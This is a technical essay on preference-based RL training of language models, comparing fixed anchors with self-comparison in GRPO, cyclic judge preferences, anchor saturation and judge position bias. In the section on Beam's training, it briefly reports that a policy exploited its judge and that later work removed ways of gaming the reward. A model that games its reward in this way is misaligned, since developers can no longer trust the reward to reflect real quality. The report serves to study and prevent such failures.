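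Within a single update, both schemes train the policy to beat a fixed set of opponents. If training starts from the reference policy, the expected first update is also the same, because anchors from the reference policy and the current policy have the same distribution. The schemes differ after that because self-comparison replaces its opponents after every update, while AGR keeps the old ones.

### What makes the gradient noisy

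Wang and colleagues write that a moving target "increases both gradient variance and training instability", but they do not derive the variance of either scheme. Gradient variance measures how much gradient estimates differ across fresh sets of samples from the same policy. Because the policy is the same for each set, the opponents' average strength and the target are also the same. A target that moves between updates can cause other problems, but it does not add to the gradient variance at any given update.

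The number of comparisons does affect the variance. Suppose two rollouts differ in quality by a small amount $\delta$, and their opponents are about as good as they are. With $n$ anchors and a Bradley–Terry judge, the difference between the rollouts' win counts has an expected value of about $n\delta/4$ and a variance of about $n/2$.

In all-pairs ranking with $m$ rollouts, the two rollouts share $m-2$ opponents and also meet each other. The shared opponents contribute $(m-2)\delta/4$ to the expected difference and $(m-2)/2$ to its variance. The direct match adds $\delta/2$ and 1, because a win for one rollout is a loss for the other. The totals are

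$$\mathbb E[W_i-W_j]\approx\frac{m\delta}{4},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(W_i-W_j)\approx\frac m2$$

Comparing eight rollouts with eight fixed anchors therefore gives the same signal and the same noise as comparing every pair of rollouts, even though it takes 64 comparisons instead of 28.

Sharing opponents also reduces the noise in both schemes, because differences between rewards then depend much less on which opponents were drawn. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) tests a related source of noise by comparing ordinary RLHF with a version that subtracts an opponent's score from each response's reward. The subtraction does not change the objective's gradient, but it makes estimates of it noisier. Leaving it out generally gave better win rates when the KL penalty was small enough. This noise comes from sampling opponents, so it can arise whether or not the policy that supplies them is changing.

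The third factor is how evenly matched the opponents are. When one side usually wins, the verdicts vary less, but the win probability $p$ also changes less with small differences in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this change is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and the noise to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the signal shrinks faster than the noise. GRPO then enlarges both when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Once rollouts beat 90% of the anchors, it takes about 22 anchors to distinguish two rollouts as reliably as eight evenly matched anchors would. Self-comparison keeps the average win rate at 50%, so in this respect it becomes the less noisy scheme as training proceeds.

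*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives a related result for rewards of 0 or 1, such as a single verdict against a single anchor. If $k$ of $m$ rollouts win, GRPO's update for the prompt equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(m-k)}}{m}$$

times the difference between the average gradients of the winners and the losers. With eight rollouts, this factor is 0.50 when four win and 0.33 when seven win. Even after GRPO's normalisation, an even split gives the strongest contrast between winners and losers.

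The shifting group mean adds little noise. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the error of GRPO's gradient estimate into two parts. The larger part shrinks as $1/m$ and equals the error of an ideal estimator that knows the policy's true average reward. Estimating that average from the group adds an error that shrinks faster, as $1/m^2$.

The low variance of fixed anchors can also be misleading. If a prompt's anchors are unrepresentative, they distort every update on that prompt in the same way, which counts as bias rather than variance. Self-comparison draws new opponents each time, so the error from an unlucky draw counts as variance instead.

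Researchers could settle the question by measuring the error of gradient estimates at frozen checkpoints, with anchors and with self-comparison. They could use the method in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026), which plots the mean squared error of GRPO-type gradient estimates against group size, at four checkpoints for each of four datasets, with the total number of samples held constant. The RRC paper doesn't report such a measurement, and no one seems to have published one.

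### Fixed targets when preferences form a cycle

A fixed target might be easier to reach even if fixed anchors do not reduce noise, but whether it is worth reaching depends on the judge's preferences.

If the judge ranks every response on a single scale of quality, the best response is also the one most likely to beat any given anchor, so fixed anchors and self-comparison have the same optimum. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) make this point about game-playing agents in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. When an agent's chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings, every opponent gives the same direction of improvement, and only the strength of the signal differs. They favour self-play in this case because its signal is stronger.

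The targets can differ when preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the policy can explain vaccines briefly, in detail or with an analogy. The judge prefers detailed explanations to brief ones, analogies to detailed explanations, and brief explanations to analogies, each 75% of the time. Which style wins most often then depends on the anchors.

| Anchors | Brief wins | Detailed wins | Analogy wins | Style that training favours |
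| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 brief | 50% | 75% | 25% | Detailed |
| 8 detailed | 25% | 50% | 75% | Analogy |
| 8 analogies | 75% | 25% | 50% | Brief |
| 4 brief, 2 detailed, 2 analogies | 50% | 56% | 44% | Detailed |

With eight brief anchors and no KL penalty, the policy eventually writes only detailed explanations. Training is stable, and the average reward climbs to a 75% win rate and stays there. Yet a policy that wrote only analogies would beat this one 75% of the time, and the reward would not reflect this. The anchors in the last row lead to the same result with only a modest surplus of brief ones. For a prompt like this one, the initial random draw of anchors could determine which style the policy learns.

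A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank detailed explanations first, brief ones second and analogies third. Another third rank brief explanations first, then analogies, then detailed ones, and the rest rank analogies first, then detailed explanations, then brief ones. Two-thirds of people then prefer detailed explanations to brief ones, two-thirds prefer brief ones to analogies, and two-thirds prefer analogies to detailed ones. A judge that accurately predicts their choices will reproduce this cycle.

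Game theory offers a target that does not depend on a chosen opponent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

When two players both use this policy, neither can gain by switching to another, so it is a Nash equilibrium. The policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the same solution and calls it the Minimax Winner, a term from voting theory. In the vaccine example, the solution is to write each style a third of the time, which gives a win rate of exactly 50% against any style or mixture. If one response beats all the others, the solution is to always produce that response.

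The usual KL penalty keeps both targets close to the reference policy but does not make them the same. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ and anchors drawn afresh from the reference policy, the best policy has a direct formula, which Calandriello and colleagues contrast with the condition for self-play:

$$\pi_{\text{fixed}}(o)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\,e^{P(o\,\succ\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})/\beta},\qquad \pi_{\text{self}}(o)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\,e^{P(o\,\succ\,\pi_{\text{self}})/\beta}$$

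The first formula depends only on the reference policy and the judge. In the second formula, the policy appears on both sides, so the solution is a policy that is the best response to itself. This solution is as well defined as the fixed target, but training has to approach it against changing opponents.

### Whether self-play reaches the equilibrium

Swamy and colleagues prove that self-play can, in one sense, find the equilibrium. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), rewards a response with its win rate against other samples from the current policy. For a language model, this is close to all-pairs ranking. They acknowledge that the reward changes with the policy, but regard this as a curriculum that guides the policy in small steps.

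Their theorem requires a "no-regret" learning algorithm, meaning one whose average performance approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. After $T$ rounds, the average of all the policies produced so far is close to the equilibrium. No opponent's chance of beating it exceeds its chance of losing to it by more than

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ is the algorithm's total regret. For common algorithms, this bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. If one policy clearly beats all the others, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, apart from logarithmic factors. A moving reward therefore does not have to slow learning down.

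The guarantee covers the average policy but not the last one. Suppose the policy starts with 60% brief explanations, 20% detailed ones and 20% analogies. Detailed explanations have the highest win rate, at 60%, so they become more common. Analogies then win more often, and once they are common, brief explanations start to win again.

The update that Swamy and colleagues analyse multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta P(o\succ\pi_t)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With very small steps $\eta$, the product of the three styles' shares stays constant, so the policy cycles from 60% brief to 60% detailed to 60% analogies and back without settling. Each style's share averages one third over a full cycle, as the theorem predicts. With larger steps, the policy spirals outwards.

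Circling is a defect because developers normally release one version of the policy, not an average of hundreds. But it can be less harmful than converging on the wrong target. At any point on this circuit, the strongest opponent beats the policy at most about 61% of the time, compared with 75% for the policy trained against brief anchors. A policy that started further from an even mixture would follow a wider circuit and do worse.

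Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated robot using a judge with cyclic preferences about direction. During training, the robot's final positions traced full circles, which matched the expected solution only on average. In a simpler task with three options, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while a policy trained with a learned reward model always settled on a single option. On ordinary control tasks, freezing the reward model partway through training consistently lowered performance. These experiments did not use anchors or language models, but they are evidence against the general claim that a fixed reward trains better policies.

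Munos and colleagues obtain convergence for the final policy by changing the opponent. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy, with a KL penalty. After $T$ updates, the KL divergence between the policy and the equilibrium of the penalised game is at most

$$\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}$$

The proof assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of every response separately, uses the exact win rates and reduces its step size on a fixed schedule. Training a neural network meets none of these conditions exactly. The bound is also loose when the penalty is weak. At $\beta=0.01$, it stays above 1 for the first 80,000 updates.

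Munos and colleagues do not expect pure self-play to converge in this way, and they note that training against a fixed policy generally does not reach the equilibrium either. In their summarisation experiment, a judge preferred the self-play policy to the one trained against a fixed policy 79% of the time, and training against a blended opponent that included a modest share of the reference policy worked best.

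### A fixed reference can stabilise moving opponents

Training can keep something fixed without fixing the opponents. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a model of repeated training with one setting for the opponents and another for the reference policy in the KL penalty. In each round, the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(o)\propto\pi_t(o)^{\kappa}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)^{1-\kappa}\,e^{\eta P(o\,\succ\,\nu_t)},\qquad \nu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

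The opponents come from $\nu_t$, which draws a share $\lambda$ from the current policy and the rest from a fixed distribution $\pi_0$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives fixed opponents, and $\lambda=1$ gives self-comparison. The parameter $\kappa$ controls how closely the penalty's reference follows the current policy, and $\eta$ controls how aggressive each round's update is.

For a three-way cycle in which each style wins with probability $\tfrac12+a$, and with uniform fixed distributions, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy oscillates around the even mixture if

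$$\kappa^2+\frac{(a\eta\lambda)^2}{3}>1$$

In the vaccine example, $a$ is 0.25. If the reference follows the policy completely ($\kappa=1$), self-comparison is unstable however small the steps are. If the reference stays fixed ($\kappa=0$), self-comparison is stable near the even mixture until $\eta$ exceeds 6.9. Drawing half the opponents from a fixed distribution doubles that limit to 13.9.

GRPO does not follow this formula exactly, but the comparison suggests that a KL penalty towards a frozen reference policy can prevent circling even when every opponent comes from the current policy. GRPO implementations that set the penalty to zero lose this protection. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) likewise notes that the last policy in its formulation of self-play may not converge without the KL terms.

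Chen and colleagues also show that training is guaranteed to converge for any preferences, cyclic or not, when the reference is sufficiently fixed and the product $\eta\lambda$ is small enough. Developers can therefore make training more stable by taking smaller steps as well as by adding fixed opponents.

Other work changes the algorithm. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a method for turning some guarantees about the average policy into guarantees about the last one. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the last policy converges under a form of mirror descent, a family of updates that includes the exponential rule above. The rate of convergence depends on the structure of the preferences.

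The penalty's reference can also be updated during training so that it lags behind the policy. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares a fixed reference, a periodically replaced snapshot, and a running average of past policies. A snapshot's lag grows from zero until the snapshot is replaced, so its greatest lag is twice its average lag. A running average has a steady lag, which Savcı finds makes training less likely to collapse. The benefit appeared only in games where ordinary self-play cycles through strategies.

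### How often cycles matter

The argument that fixed anchors make training more stable therefore depends largely on how often judges have cyclic preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured this by having judges compare answers to the AlpacaEval prompts from sets of three language models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4–8% of prompts produced a cycle, and the rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23%.

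A judge that tossed a coin for each pair among three answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so many of the weaker judge's cycles may occur because it can't tell the answers apart. Such cycles add noise to a group's ranking, but they would not make a policy keep returning to earlier behavior unless the same kinds of response formed a cycle across many updates. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models.

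Small inconsistencies still affected comparisons with fixed opponents. The ranking of the 20 models changed depending on which model served as the baseline, for example Llama-3-70B or Claude-3-Opus. A policy trained against fixed anchors faces the same problem, because its rewards depend partly on which responses the developer happened to choose as anchors.

Chen and colleagues looked for cycles in human ratings of four responses to each prompt. After filtering, they had 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 with a strongly consistent order. Their method probably overstates the frequency of cycles, because it compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, rather than on overall quality. In simulations on the cyclic sets, oscillations grew when the reference followed the policy more closely or when $\eta\lambda$ increased. The simulations didn't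 involve training a language model, so they show how the update rule can behave with such preferences but don't establish how often RLHF runs oscillate.

On the consistent sets, the same changes made the policy concentrate on a single response. Fixed opponents alone do not prevent this. If the KL penalty's reference follows the policy completely, the best response gains probability in every round until the policy produces nothing else. Under either scheme, a developer who wants varied responses needs a fixed KL reference or another safeguard.

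The RRC argument supports a narrower claim than the one it concludes with. Fixed anchors keep the objective the same between updates, so a policy that improves on it in small enough steps will not cycle. Self-comparison lacks that guarantee when preferences are cyclic. The proof does not establish that anchors make the gradient less noisy, and the fixed objective may reward a response that other responses easily beat. Stability is therefore a weak explanation for AGR's small lead over self-competitive ranking when the judge's preferences are mostly consistent.

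Developers could check for circling by having the judge compare saved versions of the policy. If the version from step 200 beats the one from step 100, and the version from step 300 beats the one from step 200 but loses to the one from step 100, the policy may be circling. If each version beats all earlier ones, that would suggest the moving target is doing no harm.

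## When anchors become too easy

Anchors stay the same as the policy improves, so rollouts beat them more and more often. When every rollout in a group beats every anchor, all the win counts are equal, so they no longer separate good rollouts from better ones and GRPO sets every advantage to zero. Only the KL penalty and any format reward still affect the update. This saturation is a more serious practical problem for fixed anchors than instability is for self-comparison.

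### How quickly the signal disappears

Suppose a prompt has one anchor, and each of $m$ rollouts beats it with probability $p$. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that they all agree is

$$p^m+(1-p)^m$$

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) uses this formula for mathematics problems that a model solves with probability $p$. It also proves that, for a given group size, the sum of the advantages' absolute values is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, which is largest when wins and losses are evenly split. The table applies both results to groups of eight.

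| Win rate against the anchor | Prompts with no signal | Average total advantage, relative to a 50% win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 80% | 17% | 73% |
| 90% | 43% | 45% |
| 95% | 66% | 25% |
| 99% | 92% | 6% |

At a 95% win rate, only about 43 prompts in a batch of 128 provide any training signal. Of the groups sampled for those prompts, 83% contain exactly one loser, which gets an advantage of −2.65, while the seven winners get +0.38 each. The policy then learns mostly to avoid its rare failures and learns little about what makes its best responses better.

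The average win rate can greatly understate how many prompts have no signal. If the policy wins 99% of the time on half the prompts and 61% on the rest, its average is 80%, but 47% of prompts have no signal, compared with 17% if it won 80% of the time on every prompt. Even at the start of training, when the average win rate is 50%, a single anchor drawn at random from the reference policy will sometimes be unusually good or bad. With an error-free judge, it ranks above all eight rollouts or below all eight 22% of the time.

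Mathematics training, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, shows how common such groups can be. Koyluoglu found that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, before training, got all eight attempts right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of 37,970 problems. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyses a GRPO run in which the share of steps with equal rewards rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the success rate below which most groups carry no gradient. For groups of eight, that threshold is 8.3%, which for easy anchors corresponds to a win rate above 91.7%.

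Developers of mathematics models often respond by changing which prompts they use. The DAPO algorithm discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and generates more until the batch is full. At a 95% win rate, filling a batch of 128 would take about 380 prompts. Before generating any answers, Koyluoglu's method predicts which prompts will produce mixed results. With this method, training improved accuracy by 5.4 points instead of 4.1, and DAPO needed about twice as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy.

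Dropping prompts that have become too easy is less suitable for open-ended tasks. A policy that solves a mathematics problem eight times out of eight has little left to learn from it, but eight vaccine explanations can all beat a mediocre anchor and still differ greatly in quality. Keeping the prompt and using a better anchor would let the reward reflect those differences.

### Anchors of different quality

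Several anchors spread over a range of quality can delay saturation. Suppose the judge makes no errors and the quality of the policy's responses follows a bell curve. With one anchor at the policy's initial average, an improvement of 1.6 standard deviations raises the win rate to 95%, and 66% of prompts lose their signal. Adding anchors at 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations above the first reduces that share to less than 0.1%, and it reaches 66% only after an improvement of 4.6 standard deviations.

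Anchors sampled from the reference policy don't spread out this far. On average, the best of eight samples is 1.4 standard deviations above the policy's mean, and the best of 256 is 2.8. Doubling the distance therefore takes 32 times as many anchors. Answers from a few models of different strength can cover the same range with far fewer comparisons.

More anchors can also hide saturation. Suppose eight equally good rollouts are all better than all eight anchors, but the judge wrongly prefers the anchor in 5% of comparisons, at random. All 64 verdicts then agree for only 4% of prompts. On the other 96%, the rollouts get different win counts only because of the judge's errors, and GRPO turns those differences into full-sized advantages. A developer who watched only for groups with equal rewards would miss this, so the average win rate is a better warning sign.

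Anchors that are too strong cause the same loss of signal, because the formula is symmetric in wins and losses. If the policy improves, strong anchors become more useful and easy ones less useful, but a policy that almost never wins may not improve enough to benefit.

In evaluation, this problem increases the number of prompts a benchmark needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a benchmark needs 617 prompts that separate two models to detect that one wins on 55% of them. To get that many, it needs 1,372 prompts in total with the dominant o3 as the anchor, and 1,012 with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor they tested.

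### Beam's anchors and five-level verdicts

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes saturation in a large training run for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. To make Beam more helpful in conversation, the company first trained a separate model with GRPO and later transferred that model's behaviour to Beam. Each training prompt had one fixed anchor, and the developers set the difficulty by choosing which model wrote it. The easiest anchors were saturated before training began, and those from mid-sized models were saturated by the end. The report does not give win rates for either group.

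Reflection also checked the anchors for accuracy. Several models wrote candidate answers to each prompt, and the developers kept the first one, in a fixed order of priority, whose factual claims were correct and up to date. They dropped the 2.6% of prompts where no candidate passed. These checks probably matter because a rollout can beat a well-written anchor that contains a factual error just by avoiding the error. Such an anchor would be easier to beat than the general ability of the model that wrote it suggests.

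The judge compared each rollout with its anchor on nine attributes, including correctness, focus and tone, and chose one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. The program converted the verdict to a reward between 0 and 1. Graded verdicts can delay saturation with a single anchor. Suppose every rollout beats the anchor, with a 60% chance of a strong win and a 40% chance of a slight one. If the judge only named winners, all eight rollouts would get the same reward. With graded verdicts, this happens less than 2% of the time. The top grade can saturate too. Once 95% of rollouts win strongly, the chance of equal rewards rises to 66%.

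Finer-grained rewards did worse. When the judge scored responses one at a time, each group's scores covered only about a quarter of the reward range. Rewards based on the judge's preference logits, the raw numbers behind its verdict probabilities, saturated during training and came close to the maximum even when differences were tiny or non-existent. This agrees with the RRC finding that a reasoning judge's probabilities make a weak reward.

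Reflection AI tried three versions of the recipe. The first improved quickly and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. The second used stronger judges and anchors but soon levelled off. The third removed ways of gaming the reward, and the model kept improving throughout training. Reflection changed the judges and anchors together, so its results do not show how much the stronger anchors helped. The third version got past the plateau by fixing the reward, so easy anchors were probably not the only limit.

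The starting policy also affects how soon anchors saturate. Successive rounds of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the starting policy's implied win rate against a fixed reference model from about 24% to 37%. Developers who improve the starting policy need to recheck whether their anchors are hard enough.

### Matching opponents to the policy

Developers can prepare anchors of several strengths and use harder ones as the policy improves. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy against saved answers from three stronger models. They gave every model an Elo rating and updated the policy's rating $R(\pi)$ after each batch. For each prompt, the program chose opponent $M$ with probability

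$$p(M)\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{|R(\pi)-R(M)|}{T}\right)$$

At a low temperature $T$, the program mostly picks opponents rated close to the policy. The policy started at 1350, and the opponents were rated 1400, 1700 and 2000. At $T=200$, one of the settings tested, the program initially picks the weakest opponent for 79% of prompts and the strongest for 4%. It picks the strongest more often as the policy's rating rises.

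After 500 steps with adaptive opponent selection, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 33.4% to 51.2%. Training against one fixed opponent gave 48.2% with the lowest-rated opponent, 51.2% with the middle one and 46.5% with the highest-rated. Adaptive selection therefore only matched the best fixed choice, but developers did not have to know in advance which opponent that was. After correction for response length, adaptive selection had a win rate of 38.0%, compared with 35.8% for the best of the three fixed choices.

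The researchers based the initial ratings on model size and estimated capability, which seems to have exaggerated the gaps between models. If the ratings were right, the policy would have beaten the highest-rated opponent only 2% of the time at first, and 83% of groups would have had no winner. Yet after 100 steps of training against that opponent, the policy's AlpacaEval win rate had risen to 44.0%, close to the 46.4% it reached by training against the lowest-rated one.

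Zhao and colleagues also trained a policy against a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy's win rate peaked at 39.8% after 300 steps and fell to 37.6% after 500, as expected from saturation. But with the length correction, it scored 37.5% and 35.7% at the same steps, no worse overall than the policies trained against stronger models. The weak opponent may therefore have mainly discouraged long answers. The program gave no reward to a response more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, so shorter opponent responses made the limit stricter.

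Jia and colleagues decided against using references from earlier rounds in BRPO because the policy would quickly surpass them. They argued that comparison with a weaker baseline would hold back learning, which they likened to training on outdated "offline" data, but they report no results for such a version. BRPO instead picks its reference at random from the current group of responses, so the reference doesn't gradually become too easy to beat.

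### How far training moves the policy

Whether anchors from the starting policy saturate depends on how much the policy improves. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two policies' win rates against the same opponent give a rough estimate of how often one would beat the other. In the RRC experiments, the policy's AlpacaEval2 win rate rose from 27.4% to 39.4% with AGR and an 8-billion-parameter judge, so the final policy would beat the starting one about 63% of the time. At that rate, even a single anchor would leave only 2.5% of prompts without a signal, and Wang and colleagues used eight anchors. Saturation had probably hardly begun, so their results do not establish how well fixed anchors work in longer training.

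Jia and colleagues started with a model that had no instruction training, and its score on their own writing test rose from 1.23 to 3.84. If those scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, the final policy would beat the starting one 93% of the time, and a single anchor would leave 56% of prompts without a signal. Their concern about outdated references was therefore reasonable for an improvement this large, though it may not apply to the smaller improvement in the RRC experiments.

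Developers may also need to replace anchors more often as training proceeds. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates between training a policy and revising the criteria by which a judge scores it, and times the switch by how much the differences between rewards have shrunk. Policy training between revisions lasted an average of 27.0 steps in the first half of the run and 21.4 in the second. A fixed schedule for replacing anchors could therefore be too slow later in training.

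### Adding anchors from the policy's own rollouts

*RankBuffer* (2026) combines anchors with self-comparison and updates the anchors automatically. For each prompt, the program keeps an ordered set of past responses, called a buffer.

1. The buffer starts with four anchors, ordered from worst to best. They come either from Nectar, a public dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt, or from the policy's first eight rollouts, which the judge ranks.
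2. The judge reads all the anchors and one new rollout, then decides where the rollout belongs: below the worst anchor, between two neighbouring anchors, or above the best.
3. If several rollouts fall in the same interval, the judge reads them together and ranks them.
4. The program joins these local rankings into one order and assigns evenly spaced rewards from −1 for the worst rollout to 1 for the best. It adds a small format reward, and GRPO computes the advantages.
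5. The program updates the buffer for the next time the prompt appears.

The program updates the anchors by three rules. If any rollouts rank above the top anchor, the best of them becomes the new top anchor, and if any rank below the bottom anchor, the worst of them becomes the new bottom anchor. The program adds at most one anchor at each end per epoch (one pass through the training prompts). If three or more rollouts fall between two neighbouring anchors, the middle one becomes an anchor, or the lower of the middle two if their number is even. The program removes an interior anchor if no rollout lands directly on either side of it for three epochs in a row.

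Suppose that five of eight vaccine explanations rank above the best of four anchors, one falls just below it, and two fall in the next interval down. AGR would give the top five equal win counts and an advantage of +0.73 each. In RankBuffer, the judge ranks those five against one another, so they get different rewards. The best one becomes an anchor, which helps separate similar explanations next time. The local ranking also makes the explanations compete more with one another, so the fifth-best gets a slightly negative advantage despite beating every anchor.

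The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 1,000 prompts for four epochs. The buffers started with four Nectar anchors and grew to an average of 5.4 anchors after one epoch and 7.5 after four. Anchors that the program had added at the top made up 71% of the highest tenth of the quality scale after the first epoch and 82% after the last. The policy was therefore already outperforming many of Nectar's best responses by the end of the first epoch.

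### When updating helped

The RankBuffer experiments tested each part of the method on four chat and writing benchmarks. The table gives the average scores and the amount of text the judge processed during training.

| Starting anchors | Treatment | Average score | Judge tokens (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nectar | Updated throughout | 57.27 | 88.8 |
| Nectar | Frozen after the first epoch | 55.01 | 68.0 |
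| Nectar | Updated, without local ranking | 54.34 | 74.1 |
| First rollouts | Updated throughout | 55.34 | 76.5 |
| First rollouts | Frozen after the first epoch | 56.54 | 60.7 |

Updating the anchors raised the average by 2.3 points when they came from Nectar but lowered it by 1.2 when they came from the policy's first rollouts. Saturation is a plausible explanation. Other models wrote the Nectar responses, so they may not have matched this policy's level, whereas the policy's own rollouts matched it from the start. The "frozen" Nectar buffers had gained anchors during the first epoch, so a completely fixed set might have done worse.

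These differences are too small to be conclusive. Starting with two, four or seven anchors gave averages of 56.10, 57.27 and 56.40 with Nectar, and 55.72, 55.34 and 57.24 with the policy's rollouts. Neither series follows a clear trend, and the changes are about as large as the effect of freezing the buffer. Training was also short. Each prompt appeared only four times, so the judge used the anchors from the first rollouts in three later rounds.

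The policy nevertheless improved greatly by the judge's standards. With updated Nectar anchors, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 31.1% to 82.8%, which implies that it would beat its starting version about 91% of the time. With frozen anchors from its first rollouts, it reached 81.6%. The same model judged both training and the benchmarks, so these gains may partly reflect that judge's preferences. Still, they suggest that frozen anchors can remain usable even after the policy has far surpassed them, as long as the judge also ranks the rollouts locally.

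Removing local ranking lowered performance by 2.9 points, more than freezing the anchors did. Without local ranking, rollouts in the same interval shared their average rank, much as rollouts with equal win counts tie under AGR. When all eight rollouts land above the top anchor, they get equal rewards, and the prompt provides no training signal. With local ranking, the judge sorts them as it would in self-comparison, so the model can still learn from the prompt.

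The anchors' text still mattered. In another test, the judge saw the anchors' labels in order but not their text, and the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 82.8% to 51.9% with Nectar anchors and from 79.5% to 54.5% with the policy's own anchors. With no anchor text to compare with a rollout, the judge could only guess which interval the rollout belonged in, and the local rankings could not correct a wrong guess.

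The simple update rules also did at least as well as a more flexible method, in which a language model chose four anchors after each round from the old ones and the new rollouts. That method had an average score of 56.60, and the judge processed 8.7% more text. The score fell to 54.98 when the model was shown the next epoch's rollouts before choosing.

### What refreshed anchors do to the fixed target

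The stability argument for AGR assumes that rewards do not depend on the changing policy. Anchors taken from newer rollouts break that assumption, but only when the program replaces the old ones. The policy's objective stays fixed between replacements.

This disruption is usually small while the policy is still improving, because GRPO cancels most of the effect of stronger anchors, as in the earlier vaccine example. In a saturated group, every advantage is zero, so replacing the anchors adds much more signal than it disturbs.

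The risk is greater when preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example, a policy trained against eight brief anchors learns to write detailed explanations. If the program then replaces all the anchors with the policy's new responses, the policy will switch to analogies, and after another replacement it will return to brief explanations. Refreshing the anchors therefore leads to the same cycling as self-comparison, but more slowly.

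Keeping some old anchors slows it further. With a mixture of brief and detailed anchors, analogies become the best choice only once more than two-thirds of the anchors are detailed. A program that keeps adding detailed anchors would eventually pass two-thirds, so keeping old ones only delays the change. Answers from a stronger outside model, such as those Reflection used, avoid this feedback because they do not follow the policy's latest style. Using them as anchors can still favour a style that other responses easily beat.

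Updating the buffer in *RankBuffer* has a different effect, because the reward depends only on a rollout's final rank within its group. If the judge made no errors and its preferences were consistent, any set of anchors would produce the same order and the same rewards. The anchors help the judge sort the rollouts, but the target is the same as in all-pairs ranking. The average reward before formatting is always zero, and one of eight nearly identical explanations must still come first. *RankBuffer*'s results are therefore evidence about how to sort rollouts, but they provide little evidence about whether a fixed target improves training.

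With AGR, replacing the anchors also makes the average reward harder to interpret. A policy that beats 80% of the old anchors might beat only 50% of the new ones, so its reward would fall even though its responses had not become worse. Developers can measure progress against a separate set of opponents. Reflection compared its models with six others, ranging from weak to strong, on 455 prompts and converted the results to Elo ratings. Those ratings predicted a 56.5% win rate for the finished Beam model against the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time.

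## Judge errors and the number of comparisons

Anchor-guided ranking and self-comparison both pass the judge's mistakes on to the policy. Extra comparisons can average out some kinds of error but repeat others, and every comparison takes compute.

### Position bias

Position bias lets some rollouts win because of the order in which the judge sees them. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured this bias by showing language models pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs, picking whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on 142 pairs and leaned far less towards either position. GPT-4o-mini usually favoured the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the task, so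 a developer can't safely measure it on one task and use the result to correct for it on another.

Position bias can outweigh differences in quality. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the responses changed one judge's accuracy on one benchmark from 29.6% to 75.8%. The average of the two is 52.7%, barely better than guessing.

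Anchors allow a simple remedy. In Beam's training, Reflection AI fixed the order for each prompt, so either all the rollouts in a group came before the anchor or all came after it. Suppose the bias adds $b$ points to the quality of whichever response comes first. A rollout of quality $q$ shown before an anchor of quality $a$ then wins with probability

$$\sigma(q+b-a)$$

The bias has the same effect as weakening the anchor by $b$ points. It helps every rollout in the group equally, so GRPO cancels most of the gain.

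A strong bias can still make an anchor too easy or too hard. If the judge picks the first response in 90% of comparisons between equally good responses, eight rollouts that match their single anchor in quality all get the same verdict 43% of the time, compared with 0.8% for an unbiased judge. Beam's five-level verdicts reduce this risk.

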